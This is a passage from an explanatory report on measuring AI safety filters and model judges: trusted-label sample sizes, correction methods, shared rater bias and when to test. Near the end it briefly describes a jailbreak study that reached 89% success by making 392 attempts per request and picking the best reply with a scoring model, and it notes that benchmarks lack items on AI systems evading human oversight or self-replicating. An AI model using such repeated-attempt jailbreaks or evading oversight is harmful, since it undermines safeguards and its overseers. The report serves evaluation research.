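In audits of health records and medical images, the method cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone, which is roughly the reduction that doubling the number of labels would give. The method relies on the labels being correct and on the auditor choosing the labelled cases at random.

### How many trusted labels a parity test needs

If two groups both have an error rate near *r*, and an evaluator wants to estimate the gap between them to within *d* with 95% confidence, the number of relevant trusted items needed per group is about

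2 × *r*(1 − *r*) × (1.96/*d*)².

For false positive rates near 10% and a margin of 5 points, this comes to 277 harmless messages per group. The last column of the table shows how many messages someone would have to check to find enough of the right kind if 10% of messages were harmful.

| Error rates compared | Margin | Trusted items per group | Messages to check per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates near 10% | 5 points | 277 harmless | about 310 |
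| False positive rates near 10% | 2 points | 1,729 harmless | about 1,920 |
| False negative rates near 20% | 5 points | 492 harmful | about 4,920 |

A test of missed harm therefore requires far more labeling than a test of false alarms. With a margin of error of 5 points, a test would also miss a true 5-point gap about half the time. Detecting that gap 80% of the time takes about 565 harmless messages per group.

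A model judge's labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but often by less than evaluators might hope. Lee and colleagues compared two uses for the same number of trusted labels: correcting a judge's results with the Rogan–Gladen method, and estimating the rate directly. If half of all replies are harmful, the correction is more precise only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies. If 10% are harmful, the judge must be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the accuracy condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

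In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model. Even with unlimited free judging, correcting the judge's verdicts took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. That accuracy was not enough because GPT-5.5 was usually right, and a judge can score well on such a model by accepting nearly every answer.

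PPI++ is safer here because it can reduce the judge's weight to zero. With large samples, it should do no worse than using the trusted labels alone.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to make better use of very small trusted samples. Their method searches for the harm rate and judge error rates that best fit all the labels together, but limits the judge error rates to a range that the trusted sample makes plausible. This stops a few unrepresentative labels from producing an extreme estimate.

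The test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot replies with safety labels, with Llama 3.3 70B judging replies from Alpaca-7B. The method lowered the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that grouped replies by the judge's confidence lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. These are reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error.

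Restricting the judge's error rates to a range biases the result somewhat if the range is wrong, and when the limits are fixed, collecting more data does not remove this bias. Shen and colleagues show that when harm is rare, the limits on the false positive rate matter most. If 5% of replies are harmful, a small mistake about the judge's false positive rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake about its sensitivity.

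### Reusing one trusted sample for several models

With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator could save a lot of work by measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every chatbot, but this works only if the rates are the same across chatbots. In the English and French example, applying the English error rates to both languages would give a corrected rate of 15.3% in each, which would wrongly suggest that the true rates are equal.

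Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two larger models judged whether the small models' reasoning on exam questions led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
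|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's trusted sample used for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate trusted samples | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate trusted samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with a shared sample made the error much worse, and both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. The judges accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction assumed that the judges were equally good at recognising both models' correct answers, so it counted as wrong many of the correct Gemma answers they had rejected.

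Separate trusted samples removed this bias, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then at least about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

Fiedler recommends checking each model's value of *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, before sharing a trusted sample between models. In biology, the two models' values clearly differed. But finding no clear difference does not prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the data were consistent with equal values of *J*, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma clearly behind with both judges. The check also requires trusted labels for each model, so sharing saves fewer labels.

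A change in one chatbot's writing style can cause the same problem. Half of the replies rewritten as stories were harmful, but the HarmBench classifier's reported rate was 39%. Correcting this with the classifier's error rates on the original replies gives 26%, which is even further from the truth. An evaluator therefore needs new trusted labels after a substantial change to the chatbot, the attacks or the judge.

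### Judges that are near chance or flag nothing

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by *J*, which is zero for a judge that is no better than chance. If *J* is 0.05, a one-point error in the apparent rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points, so no trusted sample of practical size makes the corrected rate useful.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two replies people had preferred in Chatbot Arena votes. The judges' *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, most of the possible range. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, but the 40 to 50 human labels in each trusted sample would give an interval of about 25 points on their own. With judges this weak, PPI++ mainly limits how much the judge's errors can harm the estimate.

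*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations.

If the automated check flags no defects, the apparent rate is zero and the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes specificity minus one, so the corrected defect rate is zero or negative. Prediction-powered inference would return the defect rate in the trusted sample. Either way, the automated check gives no information about how common defects are.

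The language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. An evaluator could have tried using these notes as the automated label instead. Anything a judge records before its final yes or no is worth checking, particularly if the judge almost never flags one group.

### Trusted labels with the same bias

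All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. If the people who supply them make the same mistakes as the judge, the correction will preserve those mistakes.

Suppose English speakers who learned French at school check the French replies. In 1,000 replies, they recognise all 40 harmful ones but misread 100 harmless idioms as threats. The judge also flagged all 100 idioms. The table compares the results with those from labellers who make no mistakes.

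| French replies | Accurate labellers | Labellers who share the judge's misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's measured sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Judge's measured specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Corrected harm rate | 4% | 14% |

With the second group of labellers, the judge appears to be as good in French as in English. The two corrected harm rates are 14% and 15%, so the evaluator would report almost no difference between the languages. Prediction-powered inference also gives 14%, because both methods estimate the share of replies these labellers would call harmful. Checking more replies would narrow the interval around 14% and make the wrong answer look more certain.

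An evaluator who knew the labellers' error rates could correct for their mistakes with similar algebra if those mistakes were independent of the judge's. Mistakes that the labellers and the judge share are harder to find because they appear in the data as agreement.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a quality-control system that treats reviewers as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the reviewers share a bias. Suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each reviewer approves 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. If the reviewers are independent, five approvals raise the probability that the label is right to 99.6%. If they share a misreading and approve the wrong label as often as the right one, the probability is still 50%.

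Their alternative tracks two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias. It can then request a fresh label or send the item for a final decision instead of requesting another review. In experiments where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this lowered the combined cost of mistakes and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. But the evaluator must specify in advance how likely a shared bias is and how it affects each source of labels. If the evaluator has not considered that the labellers might misread French idioms, the data will not reveal it.

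The choice of labellers therefore matters more than the choice of formula. For the French replies, fluent speakers who know the idioms should label the trusted sample, using a written criterion for harm and without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the evaluator can afford only a few fluent speakers, those speakers could relabel a random part of the existing trusted sample, which would show whether the other labellers misread the replies in the same way as the judge.

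Even good labellers miss things. In the coffee-ordering study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 conversations in common. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator overlooked.

A trusted sample also provides little evidence about groups it leaves out. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method for correcting judges may not protect groups missing from the human-labelled data. A trusted sample of 500 replies might include only a dozen in a regional variety of French, far too few to reveal that the judge, the labellers or both misread it.

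## Whether to evaluate now or wait for better labels

Good labels for every dialect take time to collect, and a company with a filter ready to release may not want to wait for them. Waiting can mean not running the parity test, running it but keeping the result private, or publishing the result but basing no decision on it. People who argue about flawed evaluations often have different kinds of waiting in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to.

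### Reasons to hold back

A company that has never tested its filter on dialect B knows that it hasn't, but one that has measured equal error rates may stop looking for problems. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, describe how this could happen in medicine. They reviewed 49 studies in which language models graded the output of medical AI. In 36, nobody tested the judge for bias, and only one study checked for demographic bias. More than half used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. A judge and a model trained on similar data will miss many of the same errors and so agree, and Li and colleagues argue that this agreement makes bias tests seem unnecessary. They infer this effect from gaps in the studies and did not observe it directly.

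The harm from a false assurance depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have hired speakers of dialect B to look for problems, the misleading result has kept people who speak that dialect from getting a better filter. If it would have released the filter untested, they are not much worse off, although the company can now cite the evaluation score to dismiss their complaints.

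A second worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, use this idea to organise a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. Once a parity figure is public, developers have a reason to improve it, and on biased labels the easiest way may be to copy the raters' misreadings. Ulurmak and Kurban are cautious about diagnosing this in particular cases, because a score can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure for several reasons. They recommend tests that change over time, which would make copying harder, but changing the messages would not help much if the same raters labelled the new ones.

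Biased labels do more lasting damage when developers train on them. Some developers use a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, as three of the 49 medical studies did. Li and colleagues warn that each round of training then reinforces the errors the judge and the model share. Wang and colleagues' theorem on group-dependent label error also shows that the true gap between groups grows as a filter fits its biased labels more closely.

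This is mainly an argument against training on the labels, because running a test doesn't change the filter. But a team that tests ten versions and releases the one with the best score is also optimising towards the labels, only more slowly.

### Proposals to bar decisions when validity is low

Two proposals from 2026 would let testers run weak evaluations but stop them from basing important decisions on the results. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, deals with tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Such a test needs a set of tasks, often some simulated users, and a way of judging the outcome. Caban gives each part a validity score between 0 and 1 and proposes that

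*V*(total) ≤ *V*(tasks) × *V*(simulation) × *V*(judgment).

If the total is 0.50 or less, nobody should use the scores for consequential deployment decisions without independent validation. If it is 0.30 or less, the testers should redesign the test before making any claim about deployment. A test that scores 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 on the three parts has a total of at most 0.39, so it would need independent validation but not a redesign.

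Caban calls the formula a conceptual model rather than a theorem and doesn't derive either cut-off. Nobody has measured the judgment part for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations, so their totals can't be calculated yet. But for τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, the other two parts are enough to show a problem. Caban puts the validity of its tasks at 0.62 and that of its simulated users at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even with perfect judgment, the total could not exceed 0.55 for the first group or 0.496 for the second. The rule would bar decisions about the second group because 0.496 is 0.004 below the cut-off. However, the 0.62 comes from the benchmark's airline tasks, and Caban applies it to the retail ones. The inputs are too rough for a result just above or below the cut-off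 to mean much.

A high score would not rule out errors that the judge shares with its human reference, because the judgment part measures only their agreement. Caban also proposes minimum levels of chance-corrected agreement: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and bias scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment. The 0.67 level comes from a standard textbook, and the other two are Caban's own. Caban warns that companies might treat these minimums as boxes to tick.

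One of the paper's own findings falls below the lowest of these levels. Caban judged that about 80% of 55 papers on evaluation misused, left out or only partly reported statistics on agreement between raters. Three language models repeated the classification, and chance-corrected agreement among the four raters was only 0.55. Caban still published the 80% figure, with the range across the four raters (61% to 84%), but based the main argument on a simpler count, in which 26 of the papers reported no chance-corrected statistic. Agreement on which statistic each paper used was 0.83. This seems a better way to handle a weak measurement than applying a cut-off, because readers can see which conclusion depends on it.

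Li and colleagues make a stricter proposal, called MedJUDGE, for medical judges. They would stop deployment if a judge's scores vary by 5% or more when someone reorders the answers or changes the scoring scale, or if the scores depend too much on an answer's length. For uses that could affect patients, they would also stop deployment if nobody had tested the judge for demographic bias. But their table of safety tests sets no pass mark for demographic bias, so a hospital could run the test, find a large gap and still meet this requirement.

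Li and colleagues also limit how often the whole system of judges may be wrong, to 30% for low-risk uses, 10% for moderate-risk uses and 5% for high-risk uses. The first limit comes from a medical benchmark on which agreement between doctors reached 0.73, leaving about 27% disagreement, which the limit treats as error. The other two are simply set lower because the risk is higher. They describe all three limits as preliminary.

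Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time, which meets the limit for moderate risk. (The paper prints 5.7%, apparently leaving out cases in which all three are wrong.) If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, which exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues chose 0.6 because general-purpose models in another study gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, which is not quite the same as a correlation. Before a hospital could apply the limit, it would have to test its own judges to measure how strongly their errors are correlated.

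### Reasons to go ahead

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can keep anyone from collecting it. Lawyers, for example, commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since the documents could be used against them in court. Unless companies have a duty to keep such records, the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

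They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring risk assessments and incident reports. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation. They are replying to researchers such as Rishi Bommasani, who want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The two sides could agree on much of this, since both accept that stronger measures may need stronger evidence.

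The argument is about regulation, but it applies fairly well to labels. Running a parity test and documenting its faults resembles process regulation, while approving or banning a filter based on the result resembles substantive regulation. However, an unnecessary form only creates some paperwork for a company, as Casper and colleagues note, whereas a misleading parity figure can do harm. The analogy therefore supports publishing the labels, the rating guidelines and the raters' disagreements more than it supports publishing a headline number.

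Casper and colleagues also observe that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. If companies tested filters only where they had good labels, they would test slurs in standard English and leave out the dialects their raters don't understand, so the groups with the worst labels would wait longest for an evaluation.

In medicine, official rules already push developers towards continuous testing. Li and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI that changes after approval, and the European Union AI Act's requirements for transparency and human oversight. Doctors cannot read everything that medical AI systems write, so these rules encourage the use of automated judges. But none of the 49 studies discussed how the FDA would classify an automated judge or what approval it might need. Caban cites an analysis that compared nearly 195,000 benchmark questions with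 a list of capabilities drawn up under the AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight or self-replication, and better labels cannot fill that gap because there are no test items to label.

Some faults in evaluations have nothing to do with labels, and researchers find them by reading and repeating published tests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to one version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, with a scoring model picking the most promising reply, while the older method had one attempt. Even a jailbreak that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. The comparison would have been just as unfair with a perfect judge. They add that such faults are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs,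 so anyone testing on doubtful labels has good reason to save every reply and every individual rating.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, mostly criticise current tests, but they also set out the case for carrying on with them. Image generators improved quickly even though critics said the usual scores were biased and didn't match what people see. The paper's other precedent is less encouraging. Researchers have spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers against deliberately manipulated pictures and have made little progress, partly because faulty evaluations made it hard to tell which defences worked. The difference may be that anyone can see when a picture looks better, while a weak defence looks fine until somebody finds the right attack. A filter that mistreats one dialect is more like the weak defence, because testers who don't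 speak the dialect won't notice the problem.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved a measurement when they had no correct one to check it against. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, early experimenters needed to know the true temperature, which required an accurate thermometer. People first trusted instruments that roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, then used the instruments to correct that sense. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, but a thermometer can show that it is warm. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better.

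Labels can improve in a similar way. Outsiders' labels are good enough to sort most messages, and comparing them with labels from a few dialect speakers shows where the outsiders are wrong. A company that waited for perfect labels before using any would never make that comparison.

The thermometer analogy has limits, which matter most for group-dependent error. Regnault's check exposes instruments that disagree, but raters with the same background, or judges trained on similar data, can agree because they make the same mistake. Training a filter on labels also moves it towards their errors, whereas reading a thermometer doesn't make the water warmer. Better instruments can converge on a physical quantity like temperature, but raters who disagree about values may never converge, however often a company revises its instructions.

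### More labels or better labels

A company that decides to test now still has to choose how to spend its labelling budget. The usual practice is to ask several raters about each message and take the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that if the aim is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, it is usually better to label more messages once each.

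Let *q* be the probability that a label is right and ε the better filter's true lead in accuracy. If the labels' errors are independent of the filters' errors, the lead that testers can expect to see is

(2*q* − 1) × ε.

Suppose labels are right 80% of the time, the true lead is one percentage point and the company can afford 3,000 labels. With one label per message, the expected lead is 0.6 points. A majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected lead to 0.79 points, or 1.32 times as much. But the company can then label only 1,000 messages, which makes random variation about 1.73 times as large. Random variation grows more than the expected lead, so the vote makes the lead harder to detect. Dorner and Hardt's proof applies to sufficiently large budgets, and a numerical search of nearly five billion smaller cases gave the same result.

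They list some exceptions. Several labels per message may be better if the messages themselves are expensive to collect, or if label errors favour the worse classifier. Group-dependent error can easily create the second situation. Let *b* be the number of messages that only the better filter gets right and *w* the number that only the worse one gets right, and let *q*(b) and *q*(w) be the accuracy of the labels on those two sets. The better filter can be expected to win only if

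(2*q*(b) − 1) × *b* > (2*q*(w) − 1) × *w*.

Suppose filter X alone is right on 120 messages and filter Y alone is right on 80. If the labels on both sets are 90% accurate, X leads 96 to 64, counting correct labels minus wrong ones. But if most of X's 120 messages are friendly greetings in dialect B, which Y and many raters mistake for threats, the labels on those 120 might be only 60% accurate. X's count would then fall to 24, and Y would win by 40. Collecting more messages with one label each would only make the company more confident in the wrong filter.

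A majority vote would help in this case, but putting X ahead would take 23 raters per message, even if their errors were independent. If most raters misread the greetings, a vote would make matters worse. Dorner and Hardt assume that a label is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and a shared misreading breaks that assumption.

The theorem also applies only to choosing the more accurate of two classifiers. Noisy labels can rank two filters correctly while giving the wrong error rates for both, so a company shouldn't rely on single labels to measure a parity gap.

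### Testing now, with checks

Some researchers recommend testing now but checking the labels wherever a conclusion depends on them. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by as much as 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, and it differed considerably even among four models built from the same base model. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

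A hundred replies are enough to detect a bias of that size. If the judge is wrong on 10% of a random sample of 100, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or about 8 for the difference between two models. Detecting a 5-point gap in a parity test would require a much larger trusted sample.

Chouldechova and colleagues want a judge's error rates reported separately for each jailbreak method as well as each chatbot, with a statistical correction where the rates differ a lot. They also ask testers to define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, and check that complying with each test request would be harmful. They set no cut-off. A team that hasn't followed these recommendations can still publish its findings but has little basis for claiming that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply all the requirements to testing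 that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, since a single real example proves that the behaviour exists.

### What the result is for

That exception suggests asking, for each use of a result, whether a plausible amount of label error could reverse the conclusion. The division into five uses below and the worked cases are original to this report.

| Use | Usually survives label error | Can easily be reversed |
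|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The filter blocks this harmless greeting | The filter has no such faults |
| Tracking one system | An update destroyed most of its ability to detect threats | An update made it slightly better or worse |
| Comparing systems | One chatbot complies far more often than another | Two chatbots with similar scores rank in this order |
| Certifying parity | The filter fails by a wide margin | The filter treats both dialects equally |
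| Deciding a release | A system that fails badly should not go out | A system that narrowly passes is safe enough |

The easiest conclusion to defend is that the filter has a fault, because someone who speaks the dialect can check the message that exposed it without relying on the other labels. Finding no faults proves much less, since a test cannot reveal errors that the filter and the labels share.

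The same label errors are present before and after each update, so tracking one system over time is sometimes safe. In the first two-dialect test, for example, raters marked 200 messages in dialect B as harmful, and the filter flagged 160 of them. Suppose an update reduces that number to 20. The raters had misread 100 of the 200 messages, but this cannot explain the fall. The old version let only 40 through, so it caught at least 60 of the 100 real threats, and the new version catches at most 20. Assuming that the raters missed no threats, detection must have fallen unless at least 140 of the 200 labels were wrong.

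Suppose a different update reduces the number of messages labeled harmful that the filter catches from 160 to 80. The engineers have taught the filter what the jokes and greetings in dialect B mean, so it no longer flags any of the 100 misread messages, and it still catches 80 of the 100 real threats. According to the labels, the share of harm it misses has tripled from 20% to 60%, so a company that relied on that score would undo the update. In fact, the filter still misses 20% of real threats, and the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags has halved, from 17.8% to 8.9%.

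Comparisons between systems are more vulnerable to judge errors, because a judge may make different mistakes on each system. If two judges can differ by 24 points more on one model than on another, a 10-point gap between two chatbots could come entirely from the judge, though a 60-point gap probably could not.

Certifying parity is the hardest use to justify, because it means showing that no important difference exists. Suppose the company promises that its false positive rates in the two dialects are within 2 percentage points of each other, and the labels show 10% in both. If 25 of the 200 messages marked harmful in dialect B were actually harmless and the filter flagged 20 of them, its true false positive rate there would be 100 out of 825, or 12.1%, and the company would have broken its promise. Raters who misread 25 messages out of 1,000 would still be 97.5% accurate. It is much easier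 to show that a filter fails, as the audit of Google's service did for texts about Jewish people.

A release decision depends on how close the result is to the company's limit. Suppose a company will not release a chatbot if more than 2% of its replies to harmful requests are harmful. If the judge flags 30% of replies, the chatbot fails even if the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, because at least 22% of all replies must then be harmful. If the judge flags 0.8%, the chatbot appears to pass. But one of the small models that Gao tested as a judge caught just 17% of harmful replies. Even with no false alarms, a judge like that would flag 0.8% of replies when 4.7% were harmful.

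The decision also depends on what happens if the company waits. Delaying a new filter leaves the old one running, and the old one may treat dialect B worse. If the new filter will launch on a fixed date regardless, skipping the test protects nobody. The company can run the test, have speakers of dialect B check the messages the filter blocked, fix the faults they confirm, and leave any claim of equal treatment out of the announcement.
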